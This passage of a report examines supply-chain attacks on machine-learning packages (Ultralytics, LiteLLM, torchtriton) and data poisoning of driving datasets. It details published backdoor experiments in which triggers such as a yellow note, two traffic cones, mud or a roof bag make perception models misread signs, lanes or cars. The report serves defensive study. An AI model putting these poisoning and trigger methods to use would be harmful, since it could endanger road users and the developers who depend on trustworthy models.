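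None of these accounts names a vehicle developer among the victims. Snyk and Schulz et al. list dependent projects including ComfyUI, an image-generation tool, and Roboflow, a computer-vision platform, but no vehicle developers. These omissions are weak evidence that no vehicle developer was affected, because such lists don't cover companies' private code, and a car maker that found a miner on a training server would have little reason to announce it.

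The package's open-source licence may discourage its use in production cars, because companies that distribute software built on the package must publish their own source code. This is less of an obstacle for prototypes and internal labelling tools. Developers can check whether they were exposed by searching their installation logs and stored container images for the four version numbers.

### TeamPCP and the stolen credentials

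The token stolen from Ultralytics allowed further attacks on the same project, but in March 2026 a group called TeamPCP used credentials stolen from one project to attack others. It started with Trivy, a free tool from Aqua Security that many projects run in their build workflows to check for known vulnerabilities. According to Akamai, the group had an access token stolen three weeks earlier through a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's repository. That workflow had the same risky kind of trigger as the one at Ultralytics.

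On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, a tool for finding security problems. They also tampered with the component that other projects use to run Trivy on GitHub. Workflows usually request such a component by a version label, and whoever controls its repository can move the label to different code. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) reports that the attackers moved 76 of 77 labels to malicious code. Projects that ran the altered component exposed the credentials on their build machines.

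Over the next three days, the attackers infected dozens of packages on npm, the JavaScript equivalent of PyPI. Their program looked for npm tokens on each infected machine and used them to publish itself in more packages. On 23 March, the attackers compromised tools from the security company Checkmarx.

The next victim was LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to many different language models. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build process, which exposed its PyPI token. On 24 March the attackers used the token to upload two malicious versions that looked for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets. The second, 1.82.8, ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used LiteLLM. On 27 March the attackers did much the same to Telnyx, a telephone library.

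PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for only about 40 minutes. A separate analysis by Daniel Hnyk, summarised in Willison's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026), found 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. The two counts are equivalent to roughly 800 and 1,000 downloads a minute, so the accounts differ mainly on how long the malicious versions were available.

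LiteLLM and Telnyx are not used to train perception models, but a driving team might use LiteLLM on a labelling server that sends images to hosted models. Stolen cloud credentials could then give an attacker access to the team's recordings.

LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process with isolated environments and stronger checks. LiteLLM says that on 21 October 2026 this new process "built, signed and published" another malicious version, 1.107.0. As in Ultralytics' first wave, the project's own process had certified malicious code as genuine. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that had been in a public repository since May and led to three stolen GitHub tokens. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers used stolen tokens both to submit the malicious release and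 to approve it. They had pointed the official process at a lookalike repository, according to *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* (Neely, 2026).

### torchtriton and the duplicate name

An attacker can sometimes reach a project's users without breaking into the project. In December 2022, PyTorch's nightly builds (daily test versions of the main library for training neural networks) depended on a package named torchtriton. PyTorch hosted this package on its own download site but had not registered the name on PyPI. Someone else registered it there and uploaded a malicious package, which pip installed because it gave PyPI priority over PyTorch's site.

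PyTorch told anyone who had installed a nightly build on Linux with pip between 25 and 30 December to uninstall it immediately. The fake package collected system settings, keys for logging in to other machines, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. It ran only if a program imported Triton, which PyTorch did not do by default. The stable releases were unaffected. The uploader later denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data, according to Wiz (2022).

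PyTorch replaced the package with one named pytorch-triton and registered a harmless placeholder for the new name on PyPI. It also asked PyPI to delete the malicious version and hand over the old name. The case is relevant to driving because PyTorch is widely used in perception research, but there is no indication that the uploader tried to alter a model.

### Which defences would have stopped each attack

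Users can pin packages to fixed versions, just as they can pin a model's revision. A lock file pins every package in a project and should also record each file's hash, so that the installer rejects any changed file. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations in March took the newest version automatically. LiteLLM's official container image used pinned packages and was unaffected. NVIDIA's instructions for Alpamayo leave pinning to the developer.

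Pinning can keep a team on software with known flaws. PyPI also suggests waiting, for example, three days before installing any new release. A three-day wait would have avoided all the malicious Ultralytics and LiteLLM versions, but not necessarily torchtriton, which was available for about five days. Waiting works only if someone else discovers the problem first, so it offers less protection against code that quietly changes labels.

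The other two defences are up to the publisher. Short-lived credentials are of little use to a thief who tries them later. In April 2026, an attacker used an old token to publish a malicious release of Lightning, a framework for training PyTorch models. Nesbitt found nothing wrong with Lightning's workflow and concludes that trusted publishing, which uses short-lived credentials, would have stopped the attack. Trusted publishing did not help in May, when attackers used a poisoned cache to get code into the publishing workflow of another package, mistralai. They took the short-lived credential from the machine's memory while it was still valid.

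Isolated builds address that weakness. The project builds each release on a fresh machine without a shared cache. A separate job, which runs as little other code as possible, then uploads the result. Outside tools such as Trivy run separately, without access to the publishing credentials.

| Attack | Would pinning by hash have protected users? | Would short-lived credentials have stopped it? | Would an isolated build have stopped it? |
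|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | Yes, if they had pinned a clean version | No, the project already used them | Yes, without the shared cache |
| Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 | Yes, if they had pinned a clean version | Yes, if the project had also revoked the old token | Only by preventing the theft of the token, because the upload bypassed the build |
| LiteLLM and Telnyx, March 2026 | Yes, if they had pinned a clean version | Probably, because the attackers used a stored token | Yes, if Trivy had run away from the token |
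| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Yes, if they had pinned a clean version | No, the official process published the release | No, the attackers controlled what it built |
| torchtriton | Yes, with the hash of PyTorch's own file | No, the attacker owned the PyPI package | No, the attack did not involve PyTorch's build |

The publisher of a workflow can also use pinning. If LiteLLM had pinned Trivy to the hash of a known clean copy, the attackers' new version would not have run. Nesbitt found about 86,000 repositories with workflows that still request outside components by a movable label. He also found 1,348 with the combination of risky trigger and shared cache that the attackers exploited at Ultralytics. That figure is an upper limit because the scanner checks only the workflow files and does not detect other protections.

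## How a dataset or model is swapped or altered before it is used

An attacker can corrupt a driving model without running any code on the developer's machine. The attacker may alter the images, labels or weights before they are published, or swap them afterwards so that the developer downloads different ones. Malware scanners don't detect these changes because the files contain only ordinary data.

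### Copies and conversions

Driving datasets are large and often require registration to download, so people put copies, called mirrors, on cloud storage and model hubs. Others convert the labels into the format their training software expects, for example by changing boxes stored as two corners into boxes stored as a centre, a width and a height. Conversion rewrites every label file, so even an honest conversion won't match the hashes of the originals. To check a converted copy, a developer has to get the original, convert it the same way and compare the results.

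An altered copy of a dataset can spread for good reasons, as with the one that Udacity, an online school, released for its self-driving course. Roboflow (2020), a computer-vision company, checked 15,000 of the dataset's images by hand and found thousands of unlabelled vehicles and hundreds of unlabelled pedestrians. It corrected the labels and published its own version, *Udacity Self Driving Car Dataset* (2020), which has 97,942 labels in 11 classes and is available in several formats.

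A developer looking for the Udacity data may find either the original or Roboflow's corrected version. Roboflow announced its changes, but someone who copies its files may not mention where they came from. If that person also deleted 50 pedestrian labels, comparing the copy with Udacity's original would show thousands of differences, nearly all of them improvements, so the developer would need to compare it with Roboflow's files to isolate the 50 deletions.

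### Names that change hands

Hugging Face identifies a model by its owner's account name followed by the model's name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that after an owner deletes their account, anyone can register the account name. That person can then upload a different model under the old full name, and any program that requests that name will receive the replacement.

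If the original owner deleted everything, programs that use the model stop working until the attacker uploads a replacement, which gives an attentive developer some warning. There is less warning if the owner first transferred the model to another account. Suppose a large company buys a driving start-up, moves its models to the company account and deletes the start-up's account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so existing code still works. If an attacker then registers the start-up's old name, the redirect stops working and the same code fetches the attacker's model.

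Saraf and Balassiano found that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that let customers deploy models from Hugging Face, still offered models whose owners had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered abandoned names, uploaded their own models and got both services to run them. Their models contained code that connected to the researchers' servers, but an attacker could deliver backdoored weights the same way, without including any code.

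Saraf and Balassiano also found reusable names on Kaggle, a Google site for datasets and models, and in thousands of open-source projects. Google now scans daily for models whose owners have disappeared and blocks their deployment. In September 2025, Saraf and Balassiano wrote that the wider risk remained. They do not report any real attack of this kind or name any driving model among those at risk.

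Pinning a revision also helps here, because the attacker's new repository would not contain that revision and the download should fail. Saraf and Balassiano also recommend keeping a checked copy of important models in the company's own storage.

An attacker who can't find an abandoned name can invent one that resembles a popular name. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021) counts at least 40 cases on PyPI between 2017 and 2020 in which attackers gave malicious packages names similar to those of popular packages. The fake OpenAI release of May 2026 worked in much the same way on Hugging Face. Look-alikes are hard to spot on a model hub because many users publish legitimate fine-tuned or compressed copies of well-known models, so an unfamiliar owner is not in itself suspicious.

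An attacker with a stolen password can replace files in the genuine repository. A malicious owner can also wait until people have reviewed a model before changing it, as happened with the chat templates in November 2026. The hub's history would show that a weight file had changed, but not what the new weights do.

### Datasets published as lists of links

Some image datasets are too large to copy, or contain pictures that the maintainer has no right to redistribute. So the maintainer publishes a list of web addresses, each with a caption or label, and users download the images from the original sites. The images may have changed since the maintainer collected them.

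In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) worked out how an attacker could alter a dataset published as a list of image addresses and captions. If a website's owner stops paying to renew its domain name, anyone can buy the name and decide which pictures appear at the old addresses. The attacker cannot change the captions in the list, but can buy domains whose images have captions that suit the attack.

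The researchers looked for expired domains in ten datasets and checked their prices. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01 percent of either LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000), two collections of captioned images. Some of COYO-700M's domains had expired before its release because its makers had taken nearly a year to collect it.

The researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 percent of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on the altered copy. The attack aimed to make the model misclassify one particular image, and it succeeded 60 percent of the time. The model was a general one, so the result does not give a success rate for driving models.

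People were still downloading these lists years after publication. The researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset, recorded who requested images from them, and returned error messages instead of pictures. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

After the researchers warned the maintainers, six datasets added a SHA-256 hash (a common type of file fingerprint) for each image. The researchers also gave img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they recorded, an option to check these hashes, but users still have to turn it on. PubFig and FaceScrub, two older face datasets, had included hashes for years, but most of the popular download scripts ignored them. Three large datasets released after the first version of the study had no hashes.

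Checking hashes also discards harmless images. Conceptual Captions 3M listed 3.3 million images in 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a user who accepted only exact matches would have discarded 62 percent of the available images. Websites often resize or recompress pictures, and either change gives a file a new hash.

### Driving videos from YouTube

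Similarly, OpenDV users download its videos from YouTube themselves. The videos take up about 3 terabytes, and users convert them into about 25 terabytes of images, according to the dataset's instructions, *OpenDV-YouTube*. The spreadsheet listing the videos gives each one's address, title, channel and length but no hash, and the instructions do not mention hashes either. The download script records failures, which would reveal a missing video but not an altered one.

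The expired-domain attack would not work directly on OpenDV, because YouTube gives every upload a new address and does not let owners replace the video at an existing one. Owners can still trim or blur a published video. Even an innocent trim could damage the dataset, because OpenDV's descriptions and driving commands refer to frames by number, at ten frames per second. If an owner cut ten seconds from the start of a video, every later label would be 100 frames out of place, and a "turn left" label could end up on footage of a car going straight.

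Attackers would probably find it easier to alter the list of videos itself. Someone with permission to edit the spreadsheet could replace one video's address with another, and everyone who downloaded the list afterwards would get the substitute. Teams can at least keep a copy of the spreadsheet they used.

Publishing hashes of the videos would be of limited help. YouTube stores each video in several formats and can recompress it, so two downloads of an unaltered video may have different hashes. The maintainers would have to specify the exact format, and users would still lose some unaltered videos.

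Researchers use OpenDV to train driving models. It was part of the original training data for VaViM, a world model that Shuai, Xie and Zeng attacked in a laboratory experiment (*BadDreamer*, 2026). They put their poisoned examples into nuScenes recordings, so the experiment does not show that anyone has altered OpenDV.

### Labels altered before publication

In all these cases, a clean original still exists somewhere. If someone alters the data before its first release, however, users have no clean original to compare against, and the publisher's own hashes will match the altered files.

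A contributor, a labelling contractor or an employee could do the tampering. Lohn imagines a data collector working for a foreign intelligence agency who labels pictures of fighter jets as passenger jets. He thinks this may be too easy to detect, and that small changes to the images would be harder to find. Contributors of driving footage could also stage scenes, for example by driving repeatedly past someone holding a particular sign. The files would then be genuine and the labels could be correct.

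Labelling contractors have the most direct access to the data. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) describes how one large developer of autonomous vehicles sends recordings to outside companies for labelling. The developer's own experts audit the results, but checking every label would cost too much. The paper presents a tool that ranks the most suspicious labels so the experts can check those first.

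One dishonest labeller may control only a small part of a dataset, such as 2 percent if 50 people share the work equally. A supervisor who writes the labelling rules or approves corrections could affect much more, as could someone who tampers with an automatic labelling model.

### How ordinary mistakes hide deliberate ones

Driving datasets contain many honest labelling errors, which make tampering harder to see. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled KITTI's training images in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, with at least 11 people judging the class of each object. Their earlier study, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), covered only KITTI's pedestrians. For nuScenes, *An Experimental Study of SOTA LiDAR Segmentation Models* (2025) cites an earlier count of wrongly labelled lidar points, the individual laser measurements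 that make up a scan.

| Dataset | What the researchers checked | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Udacity | 15,000 images | Problems in 4,986 images (33%) |
| KITTI, seven classes | Larger objects on which the annotators mostly agreed | 2.4% missing, 5.5% with misplaced boxes, 1.2% in the wrong class |
| KITTI, pedestrians only | Every visible pedestrian | At least 18% missing or inaccurate |
| nuScenes | Lidar points in the validation set | At least 5.69% wrong |

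These percentages can't be used to rank the datasets, because each study counted something different. Udacity's total, for example, includes any image with at least one error, however crowded the image is. Within KITTI alone, the share of missing objects rises from 2.4 to 57.4 percent if researchers include small objects and those in areas that KITTI's makers marked "don't care". The makers left those areas unlabelled on purpose, so the higher figure mostly reflects a different labelling policy.

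Some individual errors are serious. Kang and colleagues found that commercial contractors labelling a dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft had missed a black truck less than 25 metres from the recording car. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found boxes in widely used datasets that were up to 2.5 metres out of place. The labels had not allowed for fast cars moving during the short time a lidar takes to scan its surroundings.

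An attacker could delete 1% of the pedestrian labels in KITTI without giving an auditor who checked only the overall error rate any reason to suspect tampering. The training images have 4,487 pedestrian labels, so the attacker would remove about 45. The stricter check of KITTI found 961 missing objects across all classes, and the deletions would raise that total to about 1,006.

The auditor would do better to look for what the missing objects have in common. Honest labellers tend to miss small, distant or partly hidden objects. If 45 large, clearly visible pedestrians were unlabelled and all carried green umbrellas, carelessness would be an unlikely explanation. However, KITTI has no umbrella class, so someone would have to notice the umbrellas in the images.

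Software can flag possible label errors, but Penquitt and colleagues found that even the best tools missed up to 66 percent of the errors in KITTI's pedestrian labels. Deleted labels for large, obvious pedestrians would probably be easier to find than typical accidental errors, so the tools may miss a smaller share in a crude attack.

Auditors also have to decide which suggestions to review. *LMD* (2023) describes a tool that compares KITTI's lidar labels with a detector's predictions. With one detector, 92 of the 100 most suspicious cases were real errors, compared with 20 of 100 chosen at random. Of those 92 errors, 88 involved cars and only two involved pedestrians, so an auditor who stopped there could easily miss an attack on pedestrian labels. Reviewing each class separately would reduce this risk.

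### The public record

None of these studies of driving datasets reports a confirmed case of deliberate tampering. The incidents at Hugging Face, Ultralytics and LiteLLM were real attacks, but none of the published accounts describes altered driving data or a driving model with a backdoor. The closest case is at ByteDance, where an intern sabotaged model training in a field other than driving.

Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks on two of the link-list datasets by searching for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. They found none in LAION-400M and one in Conceptual Captions 3M. A speculator owned that domain and was using it to show advertisements. Neither dataset consists of driving recordings.

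Their search also shows how hard it is to find tampering in data that changes constantly. About 183 million images in LAION-400M, or 45 percent, had changed within nine months of its release. The researchers examined only a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains involved. They no longer had the original images, so they compared numerical summaries of the content, which can miss small alterations. They also would not have found an attacker who broke into a website without buying its domain.

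A case of tampering with a driving dataset would be even less likely to become public. The developer would first have to notice a fault that may appear only in rare scenes, then rule out an accidental labelling error. This would require the exact files used in training, which some licences require the developer to delete. Even then, the developer might prefer to fix the model quietly. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database and MITRE ATLAS depend on somebody reporting a case. ATLAS also includes exercises by security researchers, so an entry there may not be a real attack.

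The lack of confirmed cases is still some evidence that such tampering is rare. Attackers who broke into machine-learning systems for profit mostly stole passwords or mined cryptocurrency, which pays quickly and does not depend on how someone else trains a model. Altering a driving dataset offers no obvious income, and the attacker may wait years without learning whether any car was affected. Ordinary criminals are therefore less likely to try it, but this reasoning applies much less to a government or a hostile insider, who may not need the money and may be willing to wait.

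## How poisoned training data plants a backdoor in a perception model

There is no confirmed case on record of a poisoned driving dataset, so the evidence about what one would do comes from researchers who poisoned their own copies and trained models on them. In the basic method, which dates from 2017, the attacker adds a trigger to some of the training examples and gives them false labels. Through ordinary training, the model learns to associate the trigger with the false label.

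### Why training favours the backdoor

A neural network learns by lowering its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the labels. Training software adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce the average loss over all examples, and it treats false labels exactly like true ones. If a share p of the examples is poisoned, the average splits into two parts:

L(θ) = (1 − p) · C(θ) + p · T(θ)

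Here θ stands for the network's weights. C(θ) is the average loss on clean examples, measured against their true labels. T(θ) is the average loss on triggered examples, measured against the labels the attacker chose. In *Poisoning the Pixels*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write the same objective as a plain sum over both groups of examples.

In the earlier green umbrella example, the attacker poisoned 200 of 20,000 street photographs, so p is 0.01. Suppose a network gets 5 percent of the clean photographs wrong (counting errors instead of loss keeps the arithmetic simple). If it ignores umbrellas, it also gets every poisoned photograph wrong by the attacker's labels, and its total error is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 5.95 percent. A network that has learned to overlook people with green umbrellas gets the poisoned photographs right, so its total error is only 4.95 percent and training favours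 it.

Clean and poisoned examples conflict only if they require different outputs for the same input, and the trigger makes their inputs different. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which introduced the attack, explains this with two imaginary networks. One classifies road signs and the other detects only the trigger. A final layer outputs the first network's answer unless the second has detected the trigger. An attacker usually can't add a second network, because the user chooses the design. But a single large network has enough weights to do both jobs, and training on poisoned data can set them to do so.

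The network could also memorise the poisoned examples individually, in which case a trigger in a new scene would have no effect. Memorising them becomes harder as their number grows, which is probably one reason success rates tend to rise with p.

Developers normally check a trained network on a validation set, which contains examples kept out of training. If those examples are clean, the check measures performance only on the kind of input C(θ) covers. Two networks can perform equally well on clean examples and behave completely differently when the trigger appears. In their first experiment, Gu and colleagues used handwritten digits, with one bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. The backdoored networks' error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's, and in some cases it was lower. When the pixel was present, the backdoored networks gave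 the attacker's chosen answer more than 99.9 percent of the time.

Validating on a held-out part of the poisoned dataset will not reveal the backdoor, because that part will also contain triggered images with the attacker's labels. The backdoored network will score well on those images.

### The stop sign with a yellow note

Gu and colleagues then used Faster R-CNN, a detector that proposes regions of an image and classifies each one, to tell stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs apart. Their dataset had 8,612 American traffic images, with a box and a label for each sign.

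BadNets tested three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note on the lower part of the sign: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. The researchers pasted each trigger onto copies of stop-sign images, using the dataset's bounding boxes to position and size it. They labelled the copies as speed-limit signs and trained a separate network for each trigger.

| | Untampered network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
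|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on clean images | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| Triggered stop signs read as speed limits | not reported | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |

A developer who compared only the averages would have little reason to reject the network with the yellow-square backdoor. But accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 5 points with the yellow square and by 12 with the bomb. A developer who checked each class against a trusted network might have noticed a problem, though the check would not have revealed the trigger.

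A sticker can also cause errors in an untampered network. In a second version of the attack, which aimed to produce any wrong answer, Gu and colleagues tested the untampered network on the same signs with stickers. Its average accuracy fell from 90 to 82 percent, while the backdoored network's fell to 1.3 percent. The sticker alone therefore accounts for only a small part of the effect.

Finally, the researchers put a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence. This showed that a network trained on digitally pasted squares could respond to a real piece of paper. But the test used one photograph of one sign, so it doesn't establish a success rate on real roads, and the network wasn't controlling a car.

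The attacker in this experiment trains the network, like a contractor who receives a customer's data and returns a finished model. Most of the later experiments on driving models assume a weaker attacker who can only alter data.

### Neurons that respond to the trigger

To see how the networks stored the backdoor, Gu and colleagues compared the activity inside them on clean and triggered images. In the digit networks, some first-layer filters specialised in detecting the trigger. They found no such filters in the first layer of the road-sign networks, perhaps because the stickers appeared at many sizes and angles. Networks usually recognise such varied shapes in stages, with early layers detecting edges and patches of colour and later layers combining them.

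In the last convolutional layer, where the network has combined these details into larger features, the researchers found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. The other neurons in that layer behaved the same with and without it. The three groups do roughly what the imaginary second network would do, but they are part of the first network.

The finding also explains why clean images reveal so little about the backdoor. The trigger neurons barely activate on them, so they hardly affect the output. Gu and colleagues could find these neurons because they had triggered images to compare with clean ones. A developer who doesn't know the trigger has no such images. The researchers later strengthened the same neurons to help the backdoor survive retraining on Swedish signs.

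### What the attacker changes in each task

A sign classifier has one label per sign, so the attacker only has to replace one word with another. Other perception models produce more complicated outputs, and the attacker has to alter the matching part of the label.

| Task | What the label records | How an attacker can alter it | Intended mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign recognition | A box and a class for each sign | Change the class | The model reads a stop sign as a speed limit |
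| Object detection with lidar | Position, size and direction of a box around each object | Delete the box | The model misses a car |
| Lane detection | A series of points along each lane line | Move or remove the points | The model finds a lane that leads off the road |
| Segmentation | A class for every pixel | Relabel a car's pixels as road | The model sees free road where a car is standing |

The trigger also has to suit the sensor. A camera can record a printed sticker, but lidar mainly measures shape and distance, so a solid object that adds points to the scan makes a better trigger for it.

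### Lane detection and two traffic cones

A trigger for lane detection has to look ordinary on a road but almost never occur by chance. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses two traffic cones close together in the neighbouring lane near the line, one upright and one on its side. The researchers did not find this arrangement in the common driving datasets they searched.

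The researchers added the cones to between 20 and 100 of the 3,626 training images (0.6 to 2.8 percent) in TuSimple, a public lane dataset, and bent the labelled lane lines in those images in the wrong direction. They trained four lane detectors of different designs on the altered data, each with its usual settings, and tested each on 50 clean images and on the same 50 with cones added.

The line a lane detector outputs can be slightly or badly wrong, so Han and colleagues measured an angle instead of a success rate. They drew one line from the car to the end of the true lane and another to the end of the predicted lane, and reported the average angle between them.

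| Lane detector | Untampered model, cones present | 20 poisoned images, cones present | 100 poisoned images, cones present |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 1.2° | 22.3° | 24.6° |
| LaneATT | 0.9° | 24.6° | 25.4° |
| UltraFast | 0.8° | 15.8° | 20.8° |
| PolyLaneNet | 3.1° | 23.4° | 24.6° |

Twenty poisoned images caused large errors in all four models, and another 80 added little to the error in three of them. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed. The untampered models performed well when the cones were present, so the backdoor accounts for nearly all of the error. The angle was probably measured in the camera image, where perspective distorts directions, so it should not be taken as the angle a car would steer.

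In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), some of whom work with the Chinese car maker Changan, tried to make poisoned images look more natural. Pasted cones often have the wrong lighting or hard edges, so the researchers used an image-generating model to paint a cone or a patch of mud into the scene. They placed it where a small change to the image had the greatest effect on a lane detector's loss.

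The researchers poisoned 10 percent of the training images and tested four lane detectors on TuSimple, which shows motorways, and CULane, which has busier city scenes. The attack had three variants: making the lanes disappear, shifting them sideways by 60 pixels, or rotating them by 9 degrees. With mud as the trigger, the average success rate was between 67 and 76 percent on CULane and between 81 and 95 percent on TuSimple, depending on the detector. Accuracy on clean images fell by about 3 points in the worst case and by less than 2 in the others.

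These averages combine different definitions of success. For the variant that makes lanes disappear, the success rate was the share of lanes the model missed. An untampered model also misses some lanes on CULane, and the main results do not show how many it would miss with mud in view. For the other two variants, success apparently meant that a predicted point lay within 20 pixels of its position in the altered label. A rotated line barely moves near the point it turns around, so an untampered model's correct predictions there could also count as successes. The sideways shift is the clearest test because it moves the lane 60 pixels, well beyond the 20-pixel margin. Its success rate was 68 to 77 percent on CULane and 72 to 94 percent on TuSimple.

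Liao and colleagues assume an attacker who has the original training data and knows which model the victim will use. This is a strong assumption when the victim is a car maker, but the attack may not depend on it much. When they placed the mud at random, the average success rate on CULane fell by about 3 percentage points for one detector and 6 for another.

The researchers also put real cones on closed roads in four settings, by day and by night, and took 100 pictures. The poisoned model made the intended mistake 57 percent of the time. Adding artificial rain, blur or partial obstruction to the pictures lowered that rate to between 45 and 49 percent. The model had never trained on images from these roads, which makes the result more relevant to a real attack than the dataset scores. As with the Post-it note, however, the test used still images, and no vehicle followed the predicted lanes.

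### Relabelled pixels

A segmentation model assigns a class such as road, car or person to every pixel, so an attacker can target particular classes. Zhang, Tian and colleagues trained models on BDD100K, a driving dataset with pixel labels for 10,000 of its images. Their attacks made the models label cars as people, cars as road, road as cars, and pavement as road. For the first two attacks, the trigger was a faint triangle or circle about an eighth as wide as the car, placed at its centre.

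With triggers in 20 percent of the training images, the four attacks succeeded 91 to 98 percent of the time across three models. At 5 percent, the lowest rate tested, they still succeeded 88 to 93 percent of the time on the only model with reported results. Someone who contributes a few recordings to a big dataset would struggle to poison 5 percent of it, but a labelling supervisor could.

The success rate here is the share of targeted pixels that the model assigned to the attacker's class. Nearby cars cover many more pixels than distant ones, so they affect the rate most. A rate of 94 percent could mean that the model missed most cars completely or that it still labeled a few pixels correctly on every car, so the rate doesn't show how many cars vanished. A later part of the driving system could react differently in these two cases.

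The attack worked less well on rarer classes. When the goal was to make the model label an object as road, the success rate was 94 percent for cars, 75 percent for people, 41 percent for motorcycles and 1 percent for trains. Zhang, Tian and colleagues attribute the result for trains to their rarity in the dataset. A model that has seen few trains can hardly learn to treat those with a trigger differently. This limits attacks on rare objects, but pedestrians are common enough to be at risk.

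Two variants show how narrow a backdoor can be. In one, the model labeled the car with the trigger as road but still labeled other cars in the scene correctly. In the other, the trigger worked only on red cars. Both had success rates of about 90 percent or more in most settings. A tester who included the trigger in a test scene would still miss the second backdoor if the car were blue.

Most of the backdoored models did nearly as well on clean images as untampered ones. PSPNet, the oldest of the three designs, was an exception. Its clean-image score for overlap between predicted and true regions fell from 0.59 to 0.51 with a backdoor that made it label cars as people, and to 0.50 with one that made it label road as cars. A developer with a trusted model for comparison would probably investigate the drop.

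Zhang, Tian and colleagues describe how someone might print the trigger and stick it to a parked car, but did not test this. Their triggers were partly transparent shapes blended into digital images, and a real sticker would look different depending on the angle and light.

### A bag on the roof of a car

The most extensive real-world measurements come from *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2022). They trained the PIXOR detector on 3,187 scans from KITTI plus a smaller set of poisoned ones. The trigger was a large object on the roof of a car, such as an exercise ball. In the simpler version of the attack, they added the lidar points that a ball would produce and deleted the boxes labeling the cars that carried it.

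When 14 percent of the training scans were poisoned, the detector missed 92 percent of cars that had a ball of 40 centimetres radius at the best position on the roof. It missed only 74 percent when the ball was placed at random on the roof. With 2 percent of the scans poisoned, it still missed more than half of the cars with the ball in the best position. The share of cars without a ball that the detector found fell by less than 10 percentage points. The drop was 7 points for the largest ball, which is small compared with the trigger's effect, but a developer might well investigate it.

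For the road test, they mounted a lidar on a car and drove it from 30 metres to 5 metres away from a black Honda saloon. With a cargo bag on the Honda's roof, the detector missed it in 96 percent of 187 scans. With an exercise ball, it missed the car in 97 percent of 130 scans. The attack worked almost as well when the Honda was moving. When they replaced the bag with a cardboard box or a suitcase that had not appeared in training, the miss rate was 76 percent.

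These results are stronger evidence than a single photograph, but the scans came from a few drives past one car, so they are far from independent trials. The researchers also counted every miss as a success, without subtracting the misses an untampered detector would have made with the same bag on the roof. A person drove the car with the lidar, and the experiment tested only detection. A vehicle that combined lidar with cameras might still have detected the Honda.

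If a suitcase can activate a backdoor that the attacker trained with a cargo bag, ordinary luggage on the roof of a family car might activate it by accident. Accidental triggers make the backdoor more dangerous but also easier to discover, since a developer's test drives are likely to include cars with loaded roofs.

### Poisoned examples with correct labels

In the attacks described so far, someone who compared the image or scan with its label could see the mistake, such as a car with no bounding box or a labeled lane line that bends away from the painted one. Han and colleagues, and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, each found a way to avoid such visible errors.

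Han and colleagues exploited the way training software shrinks images before passing them to the network. TuSimple images are 1,280 pixels wide, and the four lane detectors reduce them to between 320 and 800. The shrinking method determines how much each original pixel contributes to the smaller image. An attacker can therefore make small changes to a large picture that turn it into a different picture when the software shrinks it.

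In the poisoned examples, the full-size picture shows a road bending right, without cones, and its label correctly follows the bend, so a person checking it would find no error. The smaller version shows a road bending left, with two cones beside it, but keeps the label for a right-hand bend. From these smaller versions, the network learns to report the opposite direction when cones are present.

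This worked about as well as altering the labels. With cones present, the average angle between the true and predicted directions was 21 to 35 degrees, compared with at most 4.3 degrees for the untampered models. The attacker has to know how the software shrinks images, but only a few methods are common, and Han and colleagues suggest including poisoned images for each. Reviewers can detect the tampering by viewing the images at the size the network receives.

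Han and colleagues tested the attack on a Baidu Apollo development vehicle and a small unmanned ground vehicle, in a car park and on an ordinary road. The small vehicle mistook a right-hand bend for a left-hand one, turned left and hit roadside trees. This was the only one of these experiments in which a vehicle acted on the false output and crashed. Han and colleagues show the real-world tests in pictures and videos but do not give the number of attempts, so the tests do not establish how often the attack would work.

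Zhang, Zhu and colleagues kept the boxes around all real cars. They added clusters of points that did not look like cars to a person but produced internal features in the detector similar to those of real cars, and put the trigger on top of them. The clusters had no boxes, which was correct because they were not cars. The detector still learned to ignore anything car-like that carried the trigger, including real cars.

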